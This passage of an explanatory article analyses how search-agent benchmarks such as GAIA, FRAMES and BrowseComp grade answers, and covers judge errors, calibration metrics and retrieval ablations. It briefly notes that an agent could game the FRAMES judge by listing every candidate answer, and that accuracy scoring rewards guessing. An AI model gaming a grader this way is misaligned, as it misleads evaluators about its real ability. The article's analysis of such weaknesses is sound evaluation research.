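Suppose the judge rejects 4% of correct answers and accepts 4% of incorrect ones, so that s and t are both 0.96. An agent with a true accuracy of 10% scores 13.2%, one at 50% still scores 50%, and one at 90% scores 86.8%. The judge's errors raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong ones. You can calculate the true accuracy from the score only if you know s and t for the answers being judged.

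Those rates can change with the task. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that model judges can prefer longer outputs or a particular style, and advises testing a judge on the specific task before relying on it. The 96% figure is good evidence of how well Gemini 1.5 Pro judges FRAMES answers with this prompt, but somewhat weaker evidence for another judge or other questions.

### BrowseComp: extracting one answer first

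BrowseComp's agents have to give an explanation, a short exact answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Chen and colleagues print the judge prompt they used for BrowseComp-Plus, where they followed BrowseComp's grading method. The judge works in four steps:

1. It extracts the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if there isn't one.
2. It explains whether any difference between that answer and the reference answer is meaningful. The prompt tells it not to solve the problem itself or argue for another answer.
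3. It answers "yes" if the two match, or if a number is within a small margin of error. It answers "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity.
4. It records the confidence that the agent stated. If the agent didn't state one, the judge records 100.

The judge is told not to solve the problem, so it only has to compare two short answers, which is much easier. This also means it should grade against the answer key even when the key is wrong.

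Very low scores are some evidence of how often a judge like this wrongly accepts answers. GPT-4o without browsing scored 0.6% in OpenAI's original BrowseComp results, according to Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, the documentation for a version that the UK's AI Security Institute maintains. If the judge had accepted 4% of wrong answers, GPT-4o would have scored around 4% without getting anything right, so the false acceptance rate in that run can't have been much above 0.6%. The rate could be higher for stronger agents, whose wrong answers are probably harder to tell from right ones.

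### Different graders make different mistakes

The table below shows how the three graders would score possible final answers when the reference answer is "Oda Brennick", the imaginary mayor from the previous section. The GAIA column follows from the code, while the other two assume a literal reading of the prompts, so a real judge might decide differently there.

| Final answer | GAIA's code | FRAMES judge | BrowseComp judge |
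|---|---|---|---|
| oda brennick | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Mayor Oda Brennick | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Brennick | Fail | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Probably Oda Brennick, but I'm not sure | Fail | Pass | Pass, ideally with a low stated confidence |
| Oda Brennick or Ida Brandt | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| I couldn't find out | Fail | Fail | Fail |

"Oda Brennick or Ida Brandt" is the most worrying case. The response contains the reference answer, which is all that the FRAMES prompt requires, so an agent could exploit this by listing every candidate it found. The BrowseComp prompt guards against this by requiring one unambiguous final answer. GAIA's code does too, because extra words prevent a match.

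None of the three benchmarks gives partial credit. An agent that names White but miscounts his time in space by one minute gets zero, just as an agent that names Anders does. The judges may be more lenient than the code about small numerical errors. BrowseComp's judge can accept a number within "a small margin of error", but the prompt doesn't define "small". One minute in 5,876 is an error of less than 0.02%, so a judge might well accept it, even though the question asks for the nearest minute.

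Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, uses OpenAI's o3-mini as its judge. Scale Labs warns that a different judge or prompt could change the verdict on edge cases, such as how much precision is acceptable, and encourages researchers to document which judge and prompt they used. This seems like the minimum a reader needs to interpret a score.

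### Saying "I don't know"

All three benchmarks count an abstention as a failure. GAIA's code converts a missing answer to the word "None" before comparing it with the key. Suppose two agents each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets the other 40 wrong, while the second gets five wrong and abstains on 35. Both score 60%, but 92% of the answers the second agent gives are correct.

This also gives agents a reason to guess. Submitting an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing never lowers the expected score, however small p is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same criticism of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark that grades on accuracy and so scores a wrong fix the same as an expression of uncertainty.

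A penalty for wrong answers would discourage agents from guessing when they are unsure. If a right answer earns one point, a blank earns zero and a wrong answer loses c points, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. An agent should therefore answer only when p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

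SimpleQA, OpenAI's earlier set of single-fact questions, has a grading prompt with three verdicts: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The prompt is reproduced by Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI systems. Researchers can use the verdicts to report wrong answers and abstentions separately. An answer that gives the right names and then expresses doubt about them still counts as correct.

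Accuracy on these benchmarks gives an agent no credit for abstaining. This is defensible in a search benchmark, since every question is supposed to have an answer that someone can find, and an agent that gives up hasn't done the task. But a user would usually much rather know that the search failed than receive a plausible wrong name.

### One benchmark, several graders

Researchers don't always use a benchmark's original grader. *BrowseMaster* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a web search agent, graded BrowseComp answers with xVerify-9B, a small model for checking answers. For GAIA, it followed earlier work in replacing the benchmark's deterministic match with a model judge, and used GPT-4o.

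Pang and colleagues' table lists BrowseMaster at 68.0% on GAIA and OpenAI's Deep Research at 67.4%. They tested on 103 questions, so 68.0% corresponds to 70 correct answers. If the judge had rejected one of those, BrowseMaster would have scored 67.0% and ranked below Deep Research. An answer like "Ed White; 5876" could change the ranking, since a model judge would probably accept it and GAIA's code wouldn't.

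Evaluation software makes it easy to change graders without changing the benchmark's name:

- OpenJarvis, an open-source project, scores GAIA by exact match and then falls back on a language model. If the fallback reviews only rejected answers, it can raise a score but never lower it.
- EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, uses a model judge for BrowseComp by default but lets the user switch to normalized exact match. This would probably lower scores, because BrowseComp's answer format doesn't include GAIA's detailed rules on articles, units and abbreviations.
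- Inspect Evals uses the model under test as its own judge for BrowseComp unless the user names another. Comparing a table of several models then also means comparing several judges.

GAIA's official leaderboard avoids much of this problem. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 questions and withheld the other 300. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* closed its board for the public questions as "no longer informative" and now accepts submissions only for the withheld set. Anyone can grade the public questions however they like. A GAIA score from a paper may therefore not be comparable with one from the leaderboard, since the grading may differ as well as the questions.

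It is hard to say how much the grading method changes scores. The cleanest test would be to run several graders on the same responses and have people settle the disagreements. For BrowseComp, the closest thing to this is Inspect Evals' comparison of its own results with OpenAI's. Inspect Evals measured GPT-4o at 0.9% without browsing and 2.5% with it, while OpenAI reported 0.6% and 1.9%. For OpenAI's o1, Inspect Evals measured 10% and OpenAI reported 9.9%.

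These results are close, but they come from new runs rather than the same responses. Inspect Evals also used only the first 276 questions for GPT-4o with browsing and the first 100 for o1. Nearly all the answers were wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often two judges would disagree on right answers in awkward formats. Such disagreements matter more now that strong agents get most of the questions right.

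### Does the agent know when it is right?

If an agent states its confidence in each answer, researchers can measure its calibration as well as its accuracy. When the agent states 90% confidence on a hundred questions, about ninety of those answers should be correct. Calibration error measures how far an agent is from this ideal. To calculate it, you sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct.

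There are two common versions. BrowseComp-Plus reports root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which Chen and colleagues say they computed in the same way as Humanity's Last Exam. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-generated proofs that also follows Humanity's Last Exam, writes out the formula:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (|Bₖ| ÷ N) × (acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ))² )

N is the total number of answers, |Bₖ| is the number in bin k, acc(Bₖ) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(Bₖ) is their average stated confidence. The other version, expected calibration error (ECE), averages the absolute gaps instead of averaging their squares and taking the square root. Inspect Evals uses ECE because, according to its documentation, BrowseComp doesn't give its formula.

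Suppose an agent answers ten questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0 points |

The RMS calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0²) ≈ 0.21, or 21%. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15, or 15%. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

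Inspect Evals' calibration errors were 13 points below OpenAI's for GPT-4o without browsing and 17 points below for o1, even though the accuracies nearly matched. If OpenAI used the RMS version, some of that difference comes from the formula.

*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. In the example above, if the less confident answers had a stated confidence of 30% and three of the five were right, the agent would be 30 points underconfident in that bin and 30 points overconfident in the other. If all ten answers were in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 60%, so the calibration error would be zero.

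Very small bins have the opposite problem. With one answer per bin, an agent that reports 50% confidence every time and is right half the time has a gap of 50 points in every bin. It is perfectly calibrated, but its RMS calibration error is 50%.

*AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers that uses the same RMS formula, puts 100 predictions in each bin. With bins of that size, chance alone can produce an error of up to about 5 points in a perfectly calibrated agent.

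### Calibration on BrowseComp-Plus

The figures below come from Chen and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a retriever that compares texts by meaning rather than by shared words. All six models date from 2025.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.12% | 9.11% |
| o3 | 63.49% | 16.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.75% | 24.51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.14% | 12.79% |
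| GPT-4.1 | 35.42% | 54.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.67% | 44.08% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4.1's calibration error is more than four times as large. An agent that was right 35% of the time and always reported 90% confidence would have about the same calibration error as GPT-4.1. Someone using these models for research would have much more reason to trust Opus 4's stated confidence, a difference the accuracy column doesn't show.

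Better search doesn't always improve calibration. When Chen and colleagues replaced the simpler BM25 retriever with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-5's calibration error fell from 13.50% to 9.11%, but o3's rose from 12.58% to 16.77%, even though its accuracy rose by 14 points. They also report that calibration error tends to fall when a model reasons for longer. With the better retriever, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models had an error of 36% at low effort and 28% at high effort. The larger model's error barely changed with that retriever and rose slightly with BM25.

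The judge's rule about missing confidence could also distort these numbers. Suppose an agent is perfectly calibrated when it answers, but on 20% of questions it says that it couldn't find the answer and gives no confidence. The judge records those as wrong answers with 100% confidence. If no other answers share their bins, the agent's measured calibration error is √0.2, or about 45%.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, because it often means that a model gives wrong answers with high confidence. In their first results, models that got fewer than 14% of the questions right had calibration errors of 73% to 89%. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that either can occur without the other. A model that is always wrong has a calibration error of zero if it always states 0% confidence, and one that is always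 right but states the same confidence has an error of 100%.

Milder versions of this can happen in practice. Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, points out that most models do badly on the exam, so stating lower confidence on every question reduces their calibration error. On easy questions, low confidence can increase the error instead. When Scale AI gave o3 a set of simple maths problems, the model got about 97% right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, for a calibration error of 24%.

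An agent can also be well calibrated without being informative. If it gets about 35% of BrowseComp-Plus questions right, it can report 35% confidence every time and have a calibration error near zero, but its confidence won't help you tell a good answer from a bad one. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalizes this. An agent with 35% accuracy scores about 0.23 if it always reports 35%, and a perfect zero if it reports 100% when it is right and 0% when it is wrong.

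## Search and planning skills behind a correct answer

An agent looking for Oda Brennick, the imaginary vet, poet and mayor, might answer from memory. Otherwise it has to write queries that find useful pages, keep searching when they don't, identify the right page among many similar ones, and combine facts from several pages. If it started with Ida Brandt as its answer, it also has to discard that answer. Researchers separate these skills by giving the agent something or taking something away, then measuring how much the score changes.

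| Skill | Test that comes closest to isolating it |
|---|---|
| Recall from memory | Remove the search tool |
| Forming queries | Give several agents the same retriever and compare the documents they bring up |
| Persistence | Vary the reasoning effort, or cap the number of searches |
| Recognising evidence | Put the right page in the results and see whether the agent opens it |
| Combining facts | Hand the model every document it needs (the oracle condition) |
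| Revising a wrong guess | Give the agent a wrong answer first, then the evidence |

None of these tests fully isolates the skill it is meant to measure. For instance, comparing queries doesn't fully remove the effect of memory, because a model that has a lot of knowledge about a subject also writes better queries about it.

### FRAMES: the same questions with more and more help

Krishna and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a strong model in 2024, on the FRAMES questions under several conditions. In one, the model answered from memory. In two others, the researchers used the whole question as a search query and added the Wikipedia articles with the highest BM25 scores to the prompt, two articles in one condition and four in the other. In the oracle condition, they gave the model every article that the annotators had listed for the question, so it only had to read and reason.

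They also built a multi-step version in which the model chooses its own searches:

1. The context, meaning the text the model has in front of it, starts with only the question.
2. The model reads the context and writes k search queries.
3. For each query, the retriever returns the d articles with the highest scores, and the software adds any new ones to the context.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for n rounds.
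5. The model answers from everything in the context.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.408 |
| One search, two articles | 0.452 |
| One search, four articles | 0.474 |
| Five rounds (k = 5, d = 2), no planning instructions | about 0.52 |
| Five rounds (k = 5, d = 10), with planning instructions | 0.66 |
| Oracle | 0.729 |

A single search helped little because it found few of the needed articles. Its recall, the share of needed articles it retrieved, was 12% with two articles and 15% with four. Low recall is expected for multi-hop questions. The question about the costume design Oscar, for example, doesn't give the year of the earlier ceremony, so a search on the question's own words is unlikely to find the right page.

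Five rounds of searching also gave poor results at first. Krishna and colleagues noticed that the model's queries lacked variety and that it never corrected itself after going in a wrong direction. They added examples of good query sequences, told the model not to repeat queries, and asked it to think step by step. The best run with these instructions scored 0.66. Better planning probably accounts for much of the improvement, but this run also fetched ten articles per query instead of two, up to a maximum of 250, so we can't tell how much from the two multi-step scores in the table.

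The 0.66 run closed a little over three-quarters of the gap between memory and the oracle condition. Better searching could have added about seven more points, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still got 27% of questions wrong when it had all the right articles, so reasoning over the facts was a bigger obstacle for it than finding them. About 80% of the errors it made with the right articles were on questions involving calculation, tables or post-processing.

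The multi-step version scored higher than the oracle version on numerical questions, so the oracle score isn't a strict upper limit. The higher score may be because the multi-step prompt told the model to reason step by step.

The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.263 from memory and 0.665 in the oracle condition. It trailed Pro by 14.5 points without documents and by 6.4 points with them, so much of the difference between the two models on FRAMES came from how much they could answer from memory.

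### BrowseComp-Plus: finding and reading

When an agent fails on the live web, it's hard to tell whether it searched badly or the search engine missed the page. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so Chen and colleagues can separate these causes by changing the retriever while keeping the same agent, or the reverse.

The collection has three kinds of document:

- **Evidence documents** support the clues in a question. There are about six per question.
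- **Gold documents** are the evidence documents that contain the answer, about three per question. The answer can be implicit. If a question asks how many papers someone published, a page listing all seven counts even if "7" never appears on it.
- **Hard negatives** look relevant but don't count as evidence. There are about 76 per question. To collect them, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and then downloaded Google's results.

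For the Brennick question, the hard negatives might be pages about other vets who write poems and other small-town mayors.

Each search returns five documents, and the agent sees only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one gold document has the answer in those first 512 tokens.

The table compares BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches meaning. The last column shows the oracle condition, in which the model receives all the evidence documents and doesn't search.

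| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-5 gained 14 points from the better retriever and made slightly fewer searches, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2. It scored 59.9% with Google's search service in place of the fixed collection. A BrowseComp score therefore depends heavily on the search engine as well as the model.

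GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with BM25 and 93.5% when it was given the evidence. It could evidently read well enough to answer nearly all of these questions, but it usually failed to find the documents it needed. The comparison with Qwen3-32B also suggests that search was the main difficulty. GPT-4.1 led by 25 points when both models had to search with the better retriever, but by only 10 when both were given the documents. According to Chen and colleagues, 50 of Qwen3-32B's failures in the latter test occurred because the documents didn't fit in its context window, so the difference in reading ability is even smaller. When it had to search, Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, even though it was prompted to use the search tool.

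The oracle condition makes reading easier than it is for a real agent because every document it supplies is relevant. A searching agent has to pick out the relevant documents from dozens of hard negatives, so "finding" includes recognising a useful page as well as retrieving it.

BrowseComp-Plus also seems to be a weak test of combining facts. In their own oracle test, reported in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) found that GPT-4o scored 87.5% with all the evidence documents and 87.4% with only the gold ones, which leave out the pages that support the other clues. A model can therefore usually pick the answer out of the gold documents without confirming every clue. FRAMES requires more of the model because its questions often need a calculation after the last document is read.

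### Forming queries

Because the collection is fixed, researchers can measure how much an agent's queries matter. When Chen and colleagues used the full text of each question as a single query, the top 100 results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B contained 47.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 saw about the same number of results with that retriever, from an average of 21.7 searches that returned five documents each, but its recall was 79%. The gap was wider with BM25, where recall was 4.7% for the full question and 61.7% for GPT-5's own queries. An agent that breaks up the question and follows leads can get reasonably good results from a fairly crude retriever.

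Liu and Zhu compared six agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agents all used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the same two tools (search and opening a document) and the same surrounding software.

| Agent | Accuracy | Recall of gold documents | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
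| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

Since the agents used the same retriever, the 27-point range in recall must come from their queries. Recall measured over the first 25 searches had a 0.99 correlation with accuracy. A correlation across six agents is weak evidence by itself, but comparisons on individual questions support it. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't, the agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

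Repeating a failed query was associated with poor performance, as it had been on FRAMES. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, sent a nearly identical query twice in a row on 5% of its moves, against 1.5% or less for the others. Trying a completely new approach had no clear relationship with success. Kimi K2.6 tried one on 70% of its moves and GLM 5.1 on 48%, and both did well.

Liu and Zhu call an error a retrieval gap if the agent never retrieved a gold document, and a utilization gap if it retrieved one and still failed. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of the six agents. In most of these cases the agent hadn't found any evidence documents, so it had been looking in the wrong area throughout.

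### Persistence

BrowseComp's makers wanted questions that reward an agent for not giving up, so you might expect more searching to produce better scores. Within a single model, it does. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have three settings for reasoning effort, which Chen and colleagues tested with the better retriever:

| Model | Effort | Searches per question | Evidence recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
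| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 1.9 | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| | Medium | 13.6 | 41.3% | 29.9% |
| | High | 23.9 | 49.3% | 34.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 2.2 | 22.5% | 24.9% |
| | Medium | 9.6 | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| | High | 18.4 | 52.6% | 42.9% |

The returns from extra searches diminish quickly. The larger model gained about 1.7 points of accuracy per extra search when going from low to medium effort, but about 0.6 from medium to high. Higher effort also makes the model think longer between searches, so these figures don't fully isolate the effect of persistence. At medium effort the two models had nearly the same recall, but the larger one was almost eight points more accurate, presumably because it made better use of what it found.

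Across agents, the relationship between searching and accuracy disappears or reverses. In Liu and Zhu's table, the most accurate agent made the fewest searches and the least accurate made the most. When agents disagreed on a question, those that were right had made 14 fewer searches on average than those that were wrong.

These results are compatible, because an agent that stops after two searches misses a lot and benefits from being made to search ten times, while one still searching after forty attempts is often no longer making progress. Liu and Zhu found that wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, mostly because the agent continued long after its last search that found anything new. Between 78% and 94% of all searches found no new evidence.

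Capping the number of searches tests persistence more directly. Liu and Zhu estimated from the completed runs that stopping each agent after 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of its correct answers, and stopping after 40 at least 97%. These are upper limits, because they assume that an agent would have given the same answer if stopped early. Even so, most correct answers don't seem to depend on extreme persistence.

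The agents searched more on the live web. On 200 questions from the original BrowseComp, GLM 5.1 made about 65 tool calls per question and scored 64.0%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 and scored 61.5%. Some persistence is probably necessary there because the web is much larger, but the agent that made more calls didn't score higher.

### Recognising evidence

An agent can ignore useful evidence that is already in its search results. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "observation neglect."

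Agents often seem to leave retrieved evidence unused. *LiveBrowseComp* analyzes agents' runs on BrowseComp-Plus, counting a piece of evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, four models used 25% to 32% of the supporting evidence they retrieved. The measure is somewhat harsh, since an agent might return to a page later or not need a second page that repeats the first. These objections apply less to Liu and Zhu's utilization gaps, which account for 36% to 48% of errors for five agents and 52% for Kimi K2.6. In 71% of Kimi's cases, it had retrieved every gold document for the question.

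Unlike those observational studies, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, changed what the agents saw. They tested two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, on 25 and 26 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Each search returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview, and the agent had to open a page to read more.

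In one condition, the researchers put a gold page at the top of the first list of results. Both agents saw it in every run, but they opened a page with the decisive information in only 36% to 46% of runs. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by an estimated 10 points for Nemotron, though Nemotron's 95% confidence interval includes zero. The improvement could have been much larger if the agents had been better at identifying which page to open.

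Longer lists of results didn't solve this either. In a separate test on 100 questions, showing 20 results per search instead of five raised recall of gold documents by 8.6 points. Accuracy changed by an estimated 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 6, so better recall doesn't guarantee a better score.

### Revising a wrong guess

Pagadala and colleagues designed their study mainly to find out whether a model can recover from its own mistake. They asked four open-weight models each BrowseComp-Plus question without any documents and kept the wrong answers. Then they asked the question again in a conversation that already contained the model's wrong answer, worded in one of three ways:

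- a hesitant guess by the assistant;
- a confident statement by the assistant;
- a statement by the user, who is certain of the answer and asks the assistant to confirm it.

The researchers combined these with different amounts of evidence. With "complete" evidence, the model received up to 3,000 words of excerpts that included the correct answer. It had no search tool, so this condition tested only whether it would change its answer. The study covered 709 questions and 26,665 combinations of model, question and condition.

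The table shows how far accuracy moved with complete evidence, compared with the same evidence and no earlier answer.

| Model | Confident assistant | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the models nearly always corrected their own confident mistakes once the right answer was available to them, but Nemotron often didn't. Its accuracy was 73.2% without an earlier answer, 57.2% after a confident wrong one, and 40.3% when the user was insistent. In that last case, it repeated the wrong answer about half the time.

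The losses for gpt-oss under an insistent user were different. It repeated the wrong answer in only 4.7% of responses, but it declined to answer in 8.3%, up from 0.4%. Some of these may be refusals to confirm the user's claim rather than failures to answer the question. The insistent wording also changed the speaker and added a request for confirmation, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

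The models did much worse when the excerpts were on topic but didn't contain the correct answer. In those cases, if the earlier answer was confident, about 82% of the answers they committed to repeated its mistake. An agent spends much of a real search in this situation, before it has found the decisive page.

The researchers then returned to the agents with search tools and put a decisive passage in their instructions. This raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with a similar but irrelevant passage. Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs and Nemotron in 21 of 52. In 19 of its runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit and returned nothing, although its instructions had contained the answer from the start. When it did give a readable answer, it was correct in 21 of 26 cases.

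Tongyi DeepResearch had a similar problem in Liu and Zhu's tests, where 38% of its runs ended without an answer, mostly because search results had filled its context window.

The experiments with search tools had only about 25 questions per model, and each condition was run only once per question, so small differences between conditions mean little. A language model, not a person, checked whether the passages were decisive. The gap between the four models in the larger experiment is more convincing, but those were all small and mid-sized models, and the strongest current agents may be better at changing course.

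### Guessing first and checking afterwards

Answers to inverted questions are easy to check, so an agent with a good guess can skip most of the search. An agent that remembers five vets who published poems can check whether any of them became a mayor with five searches. An agent that remembers none has to find the poets first, and might never come across Brennick. A model that knows more will more often have the answer among its guesses.

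This is a sensible way to search, and people do it too. How well it works depends on the question and on the first guess. Liu and Zhu describe a question that identifies a US state through clues such as its population growth and the height of its capital's buildings, and asks for the state bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another against the clues and arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 made almost the same number of searches but misread a clue about a neighbouring country. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird.

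The results were reversed on a question about the author of a 2020 article. GLM 5.1 identified the author early and checked the remaining clues, while Kimi K2.6 ran 90 searches based on guesses and never found the person. Across all 830 questions, GLM 5.1 was right on 109 that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and the opposite was true of 68.

Models can guess some answers from memory, which is a problem for a search benchmark. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this by removing the search tool and giving each model four attempts at BrowseComp. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4%. Allowing four attempts makes these numbers higher than single-attempt accuracy, but GPT-5's 26.2% on BrowseComp-Plus came from a single attempt. Testing without search doesn't show whether the models knew the underlying facts or had seen the questions in training.

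GPT-5 scored 70.1% with search and 26.2% without it, so at least 43.9% of the questions were ones it answered with search but not without it. This difference of about 44 points doesn't measure search ability alone, because partial knowledge can also help an agent search. An agent that can't name Brennick might still remember which country has a well-known veterinary poet, and that would make its queries much better.

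Liu and Zhu found that agents were right only 2.2% of the time when they missed a gold document that another agent had found. Partial knowledge may still matter, because an agent that remembers a name can search for it and will probably find the gold document, which then counts as a successful retrieval. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't separate skilled querying from querying that draws on prior knowledge.

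*LiveBrowseComp* gives some evidence that the second kind is common. It found that, for every model, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. The share rose above 60% later in the search.

In another test, the researchers removed all the evidence and gold documents from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving only the misleading ones. Six models that had averaged 26.1% without any search tool, again with four attempts, fell to 6.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a failure, since a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its search turned up nothing. That view is reasonable, but an agent that abandons a remembered answer because it can't find support for it is behaving as a careful researcher sometimes should, and the score doesn't distinguish this from being misled.

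An agent can fail even when it starts with a correct guess and the evidence is available. Pagadala and colleagues also ran searches in which the conversation already contained the right answer as a tentative suggestion. Accuracy rose from 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 34% for Nemotron, so both agents still failed on more than half of the questions.

Researchers have two main ways to reduce the effect of memory. One is to ask about things that a model can't know yet. *LiveBrowseComp*'s questions depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built, and no model scored above 2% on them without search. With search, the 11 models it tested scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4 dropped from 72.1% to 43.2%, and DeepSeek v3.2 from 51.4% to 37.6%. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions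 probably aren't just harder. Recent and obscure pages may still be harder for an agent's search engine to find, which would explain part of the drop.

The other way is to have a separate, less knowledgeable model write the final answer. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) compared two models for this role on 3,869 questions from other benchmarks. Without documents, DeepSeek exactly matched 36.7% of the reference answers and Qwen3-32B 18.6%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B because its answers would depend more on what the searching agent had found. This reduces the use of memory in the last step, but the agent that writes the queries can still use what it knows.

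### Searching with terminal tools

All of the agents so far send a query to a retriever and get back a short list of results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, removed the retriever and let the agent search the files directly with text commands that programmers use. They call this direct corpus interaction. The most important command is grep, which lists every line that contains a given string. An agent could list every line that mentions "veterinary", keep only those that also mention "mayor", and then read a few lines around each match.

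On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with the Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever and 80.0% with terminal tools. The cost of running all 830 questions fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The terminal agent correctly answered 176 questions that the retriever agent missed. For 59 of these, the retriever agent had already retrieved every gold document, and for another 83 it had retrieved some of them. The terminal tools therefore seem to have helped mainly with recognising and reading evidence.

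A smaller test on 100 questions supports this. GPT-5.4 nano, a much cheaper model, scored 45% with the retriever and 73% with terminal tools, even though it found a smaller share of the gold documents with the terminal tools (28% versus 57%). It was about equally likely to find at least one gold document with either setup, and with terminal tools it could then go straight to the relevant lines. With only grep and a file-reading tool, it scored 61%.

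Part of this advantage may come from being able to read past the opening of a document. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open full documents as well as search with the retriever, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The Sonnet agent also ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents, which offers more help with long tasks than a basic search loop.

Searching this way works less well as the collection grows. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to the BrowseComp-Plus documents and tested the Sonnet agent on 100 questions. When the collection doubled to 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and tool calls per question rose from 39 to 87. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. A common word matches too many lines in a large collection, and *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) points out that a match may be unrelated to the question. *GrepSeek* (2026),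 which trains smaller models to search with such commands, reports that strong general models can also be slow, taking up to an hour per query. Terminal tools look promising for a company's files or a fixed archive, but grep cannot search the whole web.

Better retrieval tools also raise scores. In tests for *CORE* (2026), Tongyi DeepResearch answered 4.6% of BrowseComp-Plus questions without tools, 62.6% with a basic search tool, and 70.8% with one that searches from coarse to fine. Scores from different papers should be compared with care, partly because the judge varies. Liu and Zhu used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4.1, and the benchmark's official protocol now uses Qwen3-32B, according to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026). However, a different judge is unlikely to explain the largest discrepancies. Tongyi DeepResearch scored only 52.2% in Liu and Zhu's tests, where their software rejected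 about one in nine of the model's searches because of their formatting.

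## Whether a score describes a model or a whole system

Claude Opus 5 scored 35.8% on BrowseComp when the agent could take at most one turn, 66.5% with a maximum of five turns and 89.0% with a maximum of 25 (OpenRouter, 2026, *BrowseComp search results on OpenRouter*). OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models through one interface, changed only this limit and kept the model, reasoning setting and search engine the same.

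A benchmark score therefore describes the combination of the model and its reasoning setting, the scaffold, the retriever, the budget and the date of the test. People usually quote the score with only the model's name.

### The budget can change which model wins

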